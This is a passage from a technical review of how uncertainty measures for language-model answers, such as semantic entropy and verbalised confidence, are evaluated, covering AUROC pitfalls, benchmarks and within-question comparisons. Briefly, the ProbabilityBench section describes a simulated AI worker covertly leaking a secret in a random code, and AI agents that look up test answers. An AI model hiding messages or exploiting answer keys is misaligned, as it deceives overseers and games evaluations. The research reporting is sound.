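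That last rule makes marking more consistent, but the labels then record agreement with the reference rather than truth. A faulty reference misleads both human and LLM judges. The clinicians in the obstetrics study could judge medical correctness themselves, which is a different and more demanding standard.

Human marking errors affect AUROC in the same way as any other marking errors. Suppose that half of the answers are right, and that two people make random, independent errors at the same rate and disagree on one answer in eight. Each would be wrong about 6.7% of the time, and a measure with a true AUROC of 0.85 would score about 0.80 against either person's labels. When an uncertainty measure scores below 1.0 against human labels, part of the shortfall may come from errors in the labels.

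## Tests where the answer or the right uncertainty is known

Even careful human markers make mistakes, and a correctness label doesn't show how uncertain the model should have been. Some controlled tests address the first problem by using questions with one exact answer, so that a program can mark every response. Others address the second by establishing how much uncertainty is appropriate, or by changing the information a model has and measuring whether its uncertainty changes.

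### Answers that a program can check

Amit and colleagues built a benchmark called SALT, whose six main tasks have exact answers that a program computes in advance. Models work out two kinds of matrix product, predict the output of Python functions, deduce truth values from logical formulas, swap each letter of a DNA sequence for its partner, and list all the words of a given kind in a passage. The 1,748 problems have long answers, which divide into about 55,000 small units such as the entries of a matrix. An entry of −135 is wrong if the correct value is 135. The program can generate unlimited new problems, so a model can't have memorised them.

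The researchers tested more than 50 models, taking confidence from token probabilities or from the model's own statement. They scored small units and lines, such as the rows of a matrix. They also scored whole outputs on ARC-AGI, a separate set of grid puzzles.

The AUROC of confidence scores was significantly higher for lines than for small units across the models, and on ARC-AGI it was generally higher for whole outputs too. Length may explain part of this. If each unit has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a line of five units is entirely right 77% of the time and a line of twenty only 36%. The best-ranking confidence score, the logarithm of sequence probability, also tends to fall as a line gets longer. Length predicts real errors here, unlike in the benchmarks where the marker wrongly rejected long answers, but it doesn't help to find the wrong entry in a line.

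Exact labels also depend on the marking rule. SALT compares units by position, so if a model skips one DNA letter, the program compares every later letter with the one next to its correct match. With four possible letters, only about a quarter would match by chance. The model may be confident about the later letters, which would be correct if the sequence were shifted by one place. This may partly explain why average accuracy on the DNA task was only 37.8%, although the task's rule is trivial. Amit and colleagues tried a more flexible alignment, which changed the results for some tasks, but they kept comparison by position as the more realistic test.

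### Ranking across outputs and inside one

SALT reports two AUROCs. The macro-AUROC pools the units from all outputs and compares every right unit with every wrong one. The micro-AUROC compares only units from the same output.

Suppose a model produces two outputs of ten units each. In the easy one, nine units are right and all ten have a confidence of 0.9. In the hard one, only one unit is right and all ten have a confidence of 0.3. Pooling the units gives 100 pairs of one right and one wrong unit. The right unit has higher confidence in 81 pairs, equal confidence in 18, and lower confidence in one. The macro-AUROC is therefore 0.90, but the micro-AUROC is 0.50 because confidence never varies within an output. A reader could use the confidence scores to tell which output is less reliable, but not to find the errors in it.

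For the smallest units, many models had a micro-AUROC between 0.45 and 0.70. Faulty labels can't explain these values, at least where the positions match. When a test pools answers to many questions, a high AUROC may come mostly from distinguishing hard questions from easy ones.

### Reasoning and the ranking of errors

Amit and colleagues also compared models that write out their reasoning before answering with similar models that do not. Reasoning raised accuracy by 78.2% but lowered AUROC by 23.3%. Both figures are relative changes, so an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to about 0.61, losing more than half of its margin above the chance level of 0.50. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step had smaller effects in the same directions.

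They conclude that reasoning makes models less able to distinguish their own errors. There are two other possible explanations. First, AUROC isn't comparable between models of different accuracy, and reasoning may correct the errors that were easiest to detect, leaving only the harder ones. Second, the confidence scores covered only the final answer, which comes after the reasoning. Once the reasoning has produced 135 for an entry, the model may copy that number with probability near 100% even if the calculation was wrong.

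Rerunning the whole calculation several times could reveal such an error, because the model might reach 135 once and 153 the next time. Measures based on sampling, including semantic entropy, might therefore detect these errors better than token probabilities do. SALT's main results do not include semantic entropy, so they do not show whether this is true.

SALT is a poor test of what distinguishes semantic entropy, which was invented to handle variation in wording. SALT permits only one wording of each answer, so grouping answers by meaning changes almost nothing, and semantic entropy is nearly the same as entropy over exact answers. The results also may not carry over to factual questions. The line-level ranking of confidence scores by AUROC on SALT had a correlation of 0.68 with their ranking on competition mathematics, but agreed only weakly with their ranking on MMLU-Pro, a broad test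 of academic knowledge.

### Cases with exact probabilities

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, simulated three small worlds in which they could calculate the probability of every outcome. In one, an AI worker may leak a secret letter by placing it at a fixed position in a random 16-letter code. It does so half the time. The model under test is given the code and told that the secret is one of m letters, but not told the position.

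Suppose the letter at that position is one of the m. If the worker leaked the secret, the chance of seeing that particular letter was 1/m. Otherwise it was 1/26. The probability of a leak is therefore

(1/m) / (1/m + 1/26) = 26/(26 + m),

which is 0.96 if the model knows the secret exactly and 0.76 if eight letters are possible. The same text can accompany a leak or an innocent coincidence, so even a perfect reader would sometimes be wrong.

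The researchers gave 16 models 25 example cases with their outcomes and asked for the probability in new ones. They measured the distance between the true probability p and the reported probability q with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is 0 when the two agree. Reporting 0.95 when the truth is 0.765 gives a distance of about 0.20.

More examples did not always help. In a simulated peer review, the average distance for GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50. For Jev, a model built to output probabilities for decisions, the distance fell from 0.248 to 0.203.

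Correctness labels don't distinguish avoidable errors from bad luck, but a test with known true probabilities can. In a related experiment, programs written by AI agents with access to the test answers often got every label right by looking it up. Their decisions were still worse than the best possible ones when scored against the true probabilities.

The true probability is what a reader who understood the simulated world would report. A model given 25 examples may not have worked out the rules, so it could report its own credence accurately and still be far from the true probability. The distance between the reported and true probabilities therefore combines the model's ignorance of the world with any misreporting of its belief.

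### Several acceptable answers

A model asked to name one of the three requirements for a fire might answer heat, fuel and oxygen a third of the time each. Every answer would be right, but semantic entropy would be ln 3, or about 1.10, because the answers have different meanings. The entropy would be the same if a model split its answers equally among one right answer and two wrong ones with different meanings.

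Aleatoric uncertainty comes from a question having several possible answers, and epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested whether uncertainty measures track the epistemic kind. To estimate the correct probability of each answer, they counted how often Wikipedia states it as a fact. For the fire triangle, they counted 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They did this for 468 questions from MAQA, a set of questions with several answers, and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and named the new versions MAQA∗ and AmbigQA∗.

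They defined a model's epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence from these probabilities to the model's own. When only one answer is right, this reduces to −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. High entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty in this case, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't give much to any answer, including the right one. Epistemic uncertainty can also be high when entropy is low, because the model may put most of its probability on a wrong answer, but this is rare if the model is usually right.

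The link no longer holds when a question has several right answers. Giving each of the three fire triangle answers a probability of one third would be almost ideal, with a divergence of 0.004, but the same probabilities would give a divergence of 1.10 if only one answer were right. No score calculated from the probabilities alone can distinguish the two cases. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any set of probabilities.

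They tested the prediction with a generalised AUROC, which is the probability that the question with the higher epistemic uncertainty in a pair also has the higher score. The table gives the results for semantic entropy. "Instruct" marks models trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | TriviaQA | MAQA∗ | AmbigQA∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
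| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B Instruct | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Semantic entropy was close to chance on MAQA∗ and only somewhat better on AmbigQA∗. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states did little better. The high scores on TriviaQA are weaker evidence than they seem, because the entropy and the target come from the same probabilities and, as the proof shows, must be related when there is one right answer.

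The test's target is open to dispute because it assigns high uncertainty to a model that strongly favours one of several correct answers. Suppose a model answers "heat" 98% of the time and gives each of the other two correct answers 1% of the time. It is never wrong and its entropy is only 0.11, but its divergence from the Wikipedia frequencies is about 1.9. Cases like this may explain why the scores ranked epistemic uncertainty in reverse on the most ambiguous questions.

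It's also unclear why a model's beliefs should match how often Wikipedia mentions each answer. Tomov and colleagues found similar frequencies in another large text collection, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach such frequencies with unlimited data. But their proof doesn't depend on Wikipedia. It shows that a measure based only on the spread of answers needs outside information about how many answers are acceptable.

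### Ambiguity and ignorance

When a measure is used as a filter, it matters more in practice whether acceptable answers get through. For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions, which people then checked. In each set, one question has a single right answer, another accepts any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third lacks a detail that the model would need to answer it.

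They used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) to measure how well each score works for choosing which answers to refuse. The PRR is 0 for refusing at random and 1 for refusing all the wrong answers first. The table gives averages over five models.

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
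| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Accuracy was similar on questions with one and with several right answers, so harder questions alone don't explain the drop in the middle column. A model that has learned both factions may name each half the time, which gives an entropy of 0.69. An even split between a right answer and a wrong one gives the same entropy, so the filter rejects correct answers.

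Unclear questions caused the opposite problem. The models almost never asked for clarification and usually picked one reading and answered confidently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. However, this result depends on a strict marking rule. Goloburda and colleagues counted any response to an unclear question as wrong unless it asked for clarification, even if it would have satisfied a user who meant the reading the model picked.

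How much AUROC falls therefore depends on the kind of ambiguity. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced the original question set, had already found that AUROC fell more on its questions with several answers than on the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. The paper suggests that most ambiguous questions still call for a single answer.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that semantic entropy tracked errors closely on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. They trained a program to estimate how ambiguous a question is and used the estimate alongside semantic entropy to predict errors. With answers from Qwen3 14B, this raised the PRR from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA and from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA.

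The gain may not come from recognising ambiguity. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues used the actual ambiguity labels instead of the program's estimates, the PRR reached only 0.673 and 0.471. They suggest that a graded estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The estimates may instead carry other information about errors, since the program learned from features that also predict errors. The TriviaQA labels are also doubtful. The stated share of ambiguous questions is about 16%, but the accuracies reported for ambiguous, unambiguous and all questions imply that the labels mark about 48% as ambiguous.

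A model could also say why it can't answer. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 18 models answer a question, declare it unclear, or declare it beyond their ability. Most were better at spotting defective questions than at recognising their own limits. On mathematical problems, the ordinary version of Qwen3 235B recognised its limits with an F1 score of 84.8%, while the reasoning version scored 0.0%, although the two were about equally accurate. When the reasoning version failed on a sound question, it never declared the question beyond its ability. On knowledge questions, however, Qwen3 32B recognised its limits better with reasoning, with an F1 score of 65.0% compared with 55.2% without it.

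### Changing what the model knows

All these tests compare different questions. An experiment can instead keep the question and model fixed and change only the available information. If uncertainty then changes, the difficulty of the question can't be the reason.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reported an early experiment of this kind. A semantic entropy probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal state to predict whether the model's semantic entropy is high or low. It needs only one answer when used and no correctness labels for training. On datasets absent from its training, the probe detected wrong answers better than a similar classifier trained on correctness. Its AUROC was 0.08 to 0.11 higher for short answers from three small models.

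However, a probe can succeed for superficial reasons. One medical dataset contained many yes-or-no questions, which allow few answers and so tend to have low entropy. A probe that only detected yes-or-no questions would therefore have a high AUROC.

The researchers therefore asked Llama 2 7B questions from TriviaQA with and without a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy also fell, from a cluster around 0.9, although the probe had been trained without passages. A control with an irrelevant passage would have helped show whether the probe was reacting to the information or just to a longer prompt.

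In a later experiment, reported in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026), entropy over repeated answers rose steadily as the researchers removed context, and the full context eliminated about 80% of that entropy. The models' confidence stayed high even as their accuracy collapsed. These results favor entropy over confidence as an uncertainty measure. A single AUROC could not provide this evidence because it doesn't show how each measure responds to a known loss of information.

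But uncertainty can fall much more than accuracy rises. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) had one model write the background knowledge that a question seemed to need and added it to the prompt. On law questions, uncertainty fell by 38% to 58%, while accuracy rose by only 4% to 5%. On physics questions, uncertainty fell less (14% to 34%) but accuracy rose more (7% to 14%). The added text evidently increased agreement among the answers more than it increased their accuracy.

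*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) sampled 15 answers per question with no context, with correct context and with misleading context, and found that misleading context often made models consistently wrong. Semantic entropy would then be low, which is a serious failure if the measure is used to filter out wrong answers. Scoring against correctness labels would penalize the measure for this, even though the low score might accurately reflect the model's own uncertainty, since a reader who trusted the context would also be sure.

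Entropy doesn't always rise as information is removed either, though it rose steadily in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*. *SPOT-E* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, gradually blurring the part of each picture that mattered most. Entropy was typically low when the evidence was clear and highest when it was partly blurred. Once the evidence was effectively gone, entropy could drop again because the model relied on a habitual guess or on something else in the picture.

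When a passage in the prompt supplies the information, a model can copy the answer without having learned it. Training the model on the information avoids this. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) trained models on Wikipedia facts about certain people and things, then repeated the same questions without any passage. It also tracked control entities, which helps to separate the effect of the new facts from a general effect of training. It measured uncertainty by how much interference with the model's internal workings an answer could withstand. After training, answers withstood more interference on average in every model. The models may have already learned some of these facts, so the training may have reinforced old knowledge as well as added new. The same design would suit semantic entropy, which should fall on questions about the trained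 facts and stay about the same on the controls if it tracks what a model has learned.

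## Telling hard questions apart and telling wrong answers apart

The standard test compares answers to different questions, so a measure can get a high AUROC by assigning more uncertainty to hard questions than to easy ones, even if it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. SALT found a similar weakness within single long outputs.

### Pairs within and between questions

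Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example like the earlier one with two outputs, but with whole answers. A model answers an easy question ten times, each time with a confidence of 1, and is correct nine times. It answers a hard question ten times, each time with a confidence of 0, and is correct once. The pooled AUROC is again 0.90. The within-question AUROC, which uses only pairs of answers to the same question, is 0.50 for both questions.

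Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses the relation as a formula. If λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question, then

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC.

In the example, 18 of the 100 right–wrong pairs share a question, so λ is 0.18. The right answer has the higher confidence in 81 of the other 82 pairs, so the between-question AUROC is about 0.99. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.99 ≈ 0.90.

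When a test has only one labelled answer per question, λ is zero. Farquhar and colleagues used this design, labelling only the low-temperature answer to each question, and most later teams have done the same. Even a high AUROC from this design includes no direct comparison between a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

Marking more answers per question hardly changes this if the researcher still pools the pairs. With n questions and the same number of answers to each, λ is at most 1/n, which it reaches when all the questions are equally hard. With 400 questions, at most 0.25% of the pairs contain two answers to the same question. A researcher who wants to know how well a measure distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question has to calculate the within-question AUROC separately.

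Semantic entropy gives all answers to a question the same score, so every same-question pair is a tie and the within-question AUROC is 0.50 by construction. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) note in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* that this holds for any method with one score per question, and they exclude such methods from their within-question results. The 0.50 is not evidence that semantic entropy is a bad measure, because it was never meant to rank answers to the same question.

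### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut also tested how high a pooled AUROC can get from difficulty alone, using 192,315 public solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut scored each solution by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This score uses nothing from the solution itself, yet its AUROC was 0.873 (95% confidence interval 0.870 to 0.876).

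For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was either 0 or 1. The AUROC of such a score is 1/2 plus half the difference between how often the other attempt succeeded when the scored one was right and how often it succeeded when the scored one was wrong. An AUROC of 0.873 therefore implies a difference of about 75 percentage points, which means that two attempts at the same problem usually succeed or fail together.

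The same score ranks every wrong solution to a problem above every right one. Suppose three of four solutions are right. Each right solution has two right ones among the other three, and the wrong solution has three, so the wrong solution gets the highest score. The within-problem AUROC is always 0, but this barely affects the pooled AUROC because so few pairs of right and wrong solutions come from the same problem.

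Mathematics is not a special case. On 64 graduate-level science questions, each answered 256 times by Llama 3.3 70B, the score reached 0.917.

Several teams have reported that a classifier can predict from a model's internal state, early in a solution, whether the solution will succeed, with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95. Bulut rebuilt one such classifier, which uses the internal state after the first four tokens, and tested it on 128 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the original 0.84. On the same solutions, predicting each one's success from the success rate of the other attempts at that problem gave an AUROC of 0.981.

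Bulut then applied the classifier to all 256 solutions to each of the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong solutions to compare. The within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527), which is no better than chance. So although the classifier had learned to distinguish the problems from one another, it couldn't predict which attempts at the same problem would succeed.

A further search did find some information about individual attempts. For three of the 22 problems, a classifier fitted to that problem alone had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. Failures on these problems were rare, and on two of the three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. The experiment covered only mathematics and one small model. It also used only the early part of each solution, so a measure that uses the finished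 answer might do better.

### Tests within one question

An earlier within-question test came from research on voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers to a question and taking the most frequent one. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) gave more weight to the answers in which the model was more confident. This weighting can only help if confidence differs between answers to the same question.

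They illustrate this with a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and whose confidence is 0.95 on every easy question and 0.05 on every hard one. This confidence is perfectly calibrated, and if half the questions are hard, the formula derived earlier for calibrated scores gives a pooled AUROC of 0.95. But all the votes on a question have the same weight, so weighting them by confidence never changes which answer wins.

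The researchers sampled 30 answers per question from nine models on four datasets. For each measure, they calculated the share of pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question in which the right answer had the higher confidence. They also calculated how many more answers an ordinary vote needed to match the accuracy of a weighted vote over ten answers.

| Measure | Within-question ranking | Samples saved |
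|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence, 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Verbalised confidence, 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Sequence probability, length-adjusted | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 62.3% | 46% |

The four measures are in the same order in both columns. This would happen by chance one time in 24, but there is also a clear reason to expect it. Calibration did not predict the savings, since the measure with the smallest calibration error, the 0-or-1 version of verbalised confidence, saved the fewest samples.

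Zhou and colleagues ran a broader comparison on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one of science questions, using confidence measures based on token probabilities. The table shows results for the best of their four measures, which is the average gap between the log probabilities of the most likely token and the twentieth most likely. The right-hand column gives the probability that, when the model answers one question correctly more often than another, its average confidence is also higher on that question.

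| Model | Within-question AUROC | Ranking of questions by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.674 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.647 | 0.758 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.568 | 0.732 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.529 | 0.668 |

Confidence ranked questions better than it ranked answers in every combination of the five models, the datasets and the measures. For two of the other measures, the within-question AUROC averaged only 0.53.

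The two columns are not quite comparable, because averaging confidence over many answers removes noise that remains in a single answer's score, which gives the right-hand column an advantage. The researchers therefore also ran the comparison using only individual answers. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong answer to the same question 58% of the time, counting ties as half, and higher confidence than a wrong answer to a different question 80% of the time. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, almost identical to the between-question figure, because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

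The choice of questions also explains part of the gap. Questions that a model always or never answers correctly are easy to rank against each other, but they don't enter the within-question AUROC because they have no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. When Zhou and colleagues removed these questions, the average score for ranking questions fell from 0.740 to 0.666, while the within-question AUROC was 0.615. The confidence interval for the remaining difference included zero for this measure, but not for two of the others.

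The two kinds of information also appeared at different points in a response. The first 1,000 tokens were nearly as useful as the whole text for ranking questions, but early tokens were little help in predicting whether a particular answer would be right. The information for that was concentrated near the end, which is consistent with the failure of Bulut's early classifier.

Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers that read a model's internal state over a complete short answer. Across three classifiers, two models and two datasets, the within-question AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.88. On Qwen2.5 7B's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, their own classifier scored 0.88 pooled and 0.82 within questions. Another classifier, HARP, scored 0.78 pooled and 0.68 within questions. Internal states evidently contain information about particular answers, at least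 once the answer is complete.

Some of this success may come from the labels, which were based on similarity scores such as ROUGE-L. The classifiers may have learned the scores' bias against long answers, which would raise the within-question AUROC because answers to the same question often differ in length. Testing the classifiers against human labels for several answers per question would show how much of the success remains.

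### Predictors that see only the question

Most existing datasets have one marked answer per question, which is too few to calculate a within-question AUROC. Researchers can still compare a measure with a question-only baseline, which predicts errors from the question or its general difficulty without using the particular answer.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) distinguishes information about the question, which is the same for every model, from information about the model, such as whether it has learned a fact. The paper describes several ways to predict errors from the question alone. A model that guesses between two options is right about half the time, whereas a guess at an open question is almost always wrong, so a predictor that recognises two-option questions can do well without using any information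 about the model. A predictor can also use the question's subject, because a model may be strong in science and weak in history. Incomplete reference answers can also make errors predictable from the question. If the only accepted field for Daniel Bernoulli is physics, the marker will reject "mathematics" whichever model gives it.

One proposal is to subtract the performance of a question-only predictor from that of the full predictor, and attribute the remainder to the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This may underestimate that awareness. If a model knows science but not history, the subject of a question helps predict whether the model knows the answer, and the subtraction attributes all of this overlap to the question.

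*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked errors in descriptions of structured data, answers to questions, and summaries. For Llama 2 7B, it compares ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses internal states, with a rule that flags every description of data and accepts everything else.

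| | Data descriptions | Answers | Summaries | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of texts with errors | 86% | 52% | 46% | |
| AUROC of ReDeEP | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| AUROC of the rule | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

ReDeEP's overall AUROC was higher than its AUROC on any single task, and on data descriptions it did worse than chance. The rule, which uses only the task, nearly matched ReDeEP's overall score. Semantic entropy probes, which are classifiers that estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal state, scored 0.714 overall, against 0.712 for the rule. The probes may have done more than identify the task, but their overall score is no evidence that they did. Identifying the task would have been easy, since a simple classifier that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on internal states identified the data descriptions perfectly.

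*FactCheckmate* (2024) reported the opposite. A classifier that saw only the questions predicted errors with close to 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, while one that read the model's internal states exceeded 70%. The paper concludes that difficulty did not contribute to the result. That conclusion is too strong, because the model's internal states may represent a question's difficulty better than a separate classifier can infer it from the text. A question-only baseline can show that difficulty could explain a result, but its failure doesn't rule difficulty out, because the baseline may be weak.

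Bulut made a stronger comparison, using a baseline built from each mathematics problem's human difficulty rating, its topic, simple features of its text, and which of two models was answering. This baseline alone gave an AUROC of 0.83. Adding measurements from the first 512 tokens of the solution raised it to 0.85, but the confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to 0.17. The test showed no clear benefit but was too small to rule out a moderate one.

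### Confidence with difficulty held constant

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that confidence reflects more than general difficulty, in *Confidence Comes from Experience*. They tested four models on nine benchmarks, ranging from academic questions to tasks that require using software. They compared ordinary verbalised confidence with a method called XConf, which looks up similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence and calculates how often the model succeeded. XConf then shows the model some of this record, asks for a revised confidence, and averages the two numbers.

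To hold difficulty constant, the researchers counted how many of the other three models had solved each task and compared only answers to tasks with the same count.

| Measure | AUROC, all pairs | AUROC, equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Success rate on similar past tasks | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| XConf | 0.84 | 0.79 |

If confidence had reflected only how hard a task is for models in general, the right-hand figures would have been close to 0.50. The figure for verbalised confidence fell by only about 0.03. The count has just four levels, so some differences in general difficulty probably remained within each level, but they are unlikely to account for most of the result.

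This doesn't contradict Bulut's finding. Zhang and colleagues still compared answers to different tasks, and two tasks that are equally hard for the other three models may not be equally hard for the fourth. They conclude that past experience supplies information about how hard a task is for the fourth model. Bulut compared attempts by the same model at the same problem, which also holds constant how hard the problem is for that model. A measure can therefore do well in Zhang and colleagues' comparison and no better than chance in Bulut's.

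### When difficulty is a rival explanation

The distinction gives semantic entropy a good defence. A question is hard for a particular model when the model is likely to get it wrong, often because it hasn't learned the answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect questions on which a model has no stable answer. If the measure's AUROC comes from separating questions that are hard for the model from ones that are easy for it, it is working as designed, and that is sufficient for a system that gives one answer per question and declines to answer doubtful questions.

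Difficulty does become a rival explanation when the claim is about a particular answer. Semantic entropy can't be used to pick the best of ten sampled answers or find the wrong ones, because it gives one score to the whole set. The same samples can give each answer its own score, such as the share of samples that agree with it, but that score always ranks the largest group highest. In the earlier case of ten answers in groups of 6, 3 and 1, agreement has a within-question AUROC of 1.0 if the group of six is right. If the group of three is right, only 3 of the 21 right–wrong pairs are in the correct order, and the AUROC is 0.14.

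In the other case, obscure questions may raise both the entropy and the error rate of every model. A program could then predict the errors from the questions alone, without using the model. Semantic entropy would still work as a filter, but its AUROC would be poor evidence that it measures the state of this particular model.

To test whether semantic entropy detects wrong answers or only hard questions, one could swap the correctness labels of two models that are about equally accurate but fail on different questions. If model A's semantic entropy predicts A's errors much better than B's, it must contain information specific to A. If it predicts both equally well, the difficulty the models share is enough to explain its success. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with XConf's records. Another model's record usually worked almost as well as the model's own, but it did much worse on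 BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks on which the four models' errors agreed least. Much of the difficulty in common benchmarks therefore seems to be shared across models, and a model's own record seems to matter mainly where the models' errors differ.

Separating the two kinds of information is also useful in practice. Zhou and colleagues used confidence early in a response to decide how many answers to sample for each question, and confidence near the end to weight the votes. Compared with an ordinary vote over 256 answers, this generated 82% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%. The reduction in tokens came from the information about questions, while the weaker information about individual answers improved accuracy, though for only four of the five models.

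### How pooling datasets can reverse a ranking

Pooling datasets of different difficulty can also change which measure appears best. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right on an easy dataset and 20 of 100 right on a hard one. Measure A gives every answer on the easy dataset the same high confidence and every answer on the hard dataset the same low confidence, so its AUROC within each dataset is 0.50. Measure B has an AUROC of 0.70 within each dataset, and its score distributions for right and wrong answers are the same on both. When the two datasets are pooled, A's AUROC rises to 0.80 while B's stays at 0.70.

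Pooling the datasets gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers, which form 10,000 pairs. Measure A orders 80 × 80 = 6,400 of them correctly and 20 × 20 = 400 incorrectly, and ties the other 3,200, so its pooled AUROC is 0.80. Measure B's is still 0.70, because its scores don't depend on which dataset an answer comes from. Measure A therefore has the higher AUROC on the pooled data, although it can't separate right answers from wrong ones within either dataset.

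Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, found such reversals in real results. They tested models that accept pictures and sound as well as text on four groups of questions, with accuracies from about 40% to over 80%. Semantic volume measures how widely the embeddings of the sampled answers spread. Grounding measures how closely each reasoning step matches some part of the picture or sound. Self-probing asks the model for the probability that its answer is correct. The chain score selects or combines several measures of the reasoning, including grounding.

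| Model and measure | Pooled AUROC | Average over the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: semantic volume | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: grounding | 0.612 | 0.610 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5: self-probing | 0.698 | 0.656 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5: chain score | 0.650 | 0.660 |

Self-probing led the chain score by almost 0.05 in AUROC on the pooled questions but trailed it slightly when AUROC was averaged over the groups. Ghinassi and colleagues explain that the model stated higher confidence on the groups where it did better, which raises the pooled AUROC. The averages differ by less than 0.01, too little to show that grounding or the chain score is better. The reversal mainly shows that the pooled leads were not evidence of better discrimination within each group.

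Pooling can be appropriate when a company's system will receive easy and hard questions in the same proportions as the pooled data. Measure A would then be the better filter, since refusing the hard dataset removes most of the errors. The pooled AUROC measures what the company needs to know in this case, but the ranking may not hold for a different mix. Reporting each dataset separately, as Farquhar and colleagues did, shows when a measure's performance depends on the mix. Difficulty can still vary within a dataset, which may include trivia about both famous people and minor rivers.

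### Ten samples from one question

AUROC summarises a measure's performance over hundreds of questions, but a user often wants to know how uncertain the model is about one question. Discrete semantic entropy has a large sampling error for a single question because it is estimated from about ten answers.

Suppose a model gives its main answer 80% of the time and one other answer 20% of the time. Its true entropy is 0.50. The probability that ten samples all give the main answer is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the measured entropy is then 0. The table shows how this probability changes with the main answer's share, assuming only one alternative.

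| Share of main answer | True entropy | Ten samples all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.06 | 90% |
| 95% | 0.20 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 35% |
| 80% | 0.50 | 11% |
| 70% | 0.61 | 3% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.2% |

Ten matching answers are therefore strong evidence that the model is not evenly split, but weak evidence that it is certain. With 95% confidence, they rule out only a probability below about 74% for that answer. Ruling out a probability below 95% takes 59 matching answers, and ruling out one below 99% takes 299. With five samples, the number used in *OpenHalDet*, a model that gives its main answer 80% of the time would give it all five times, and so appear certain, in about a third of runs.

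How often a zero is misleading also depends on the other questions. If half of the questions always get the same answer and the other half get their main answer 90% of the time, about a quarter of all zeros come from the less certain half.

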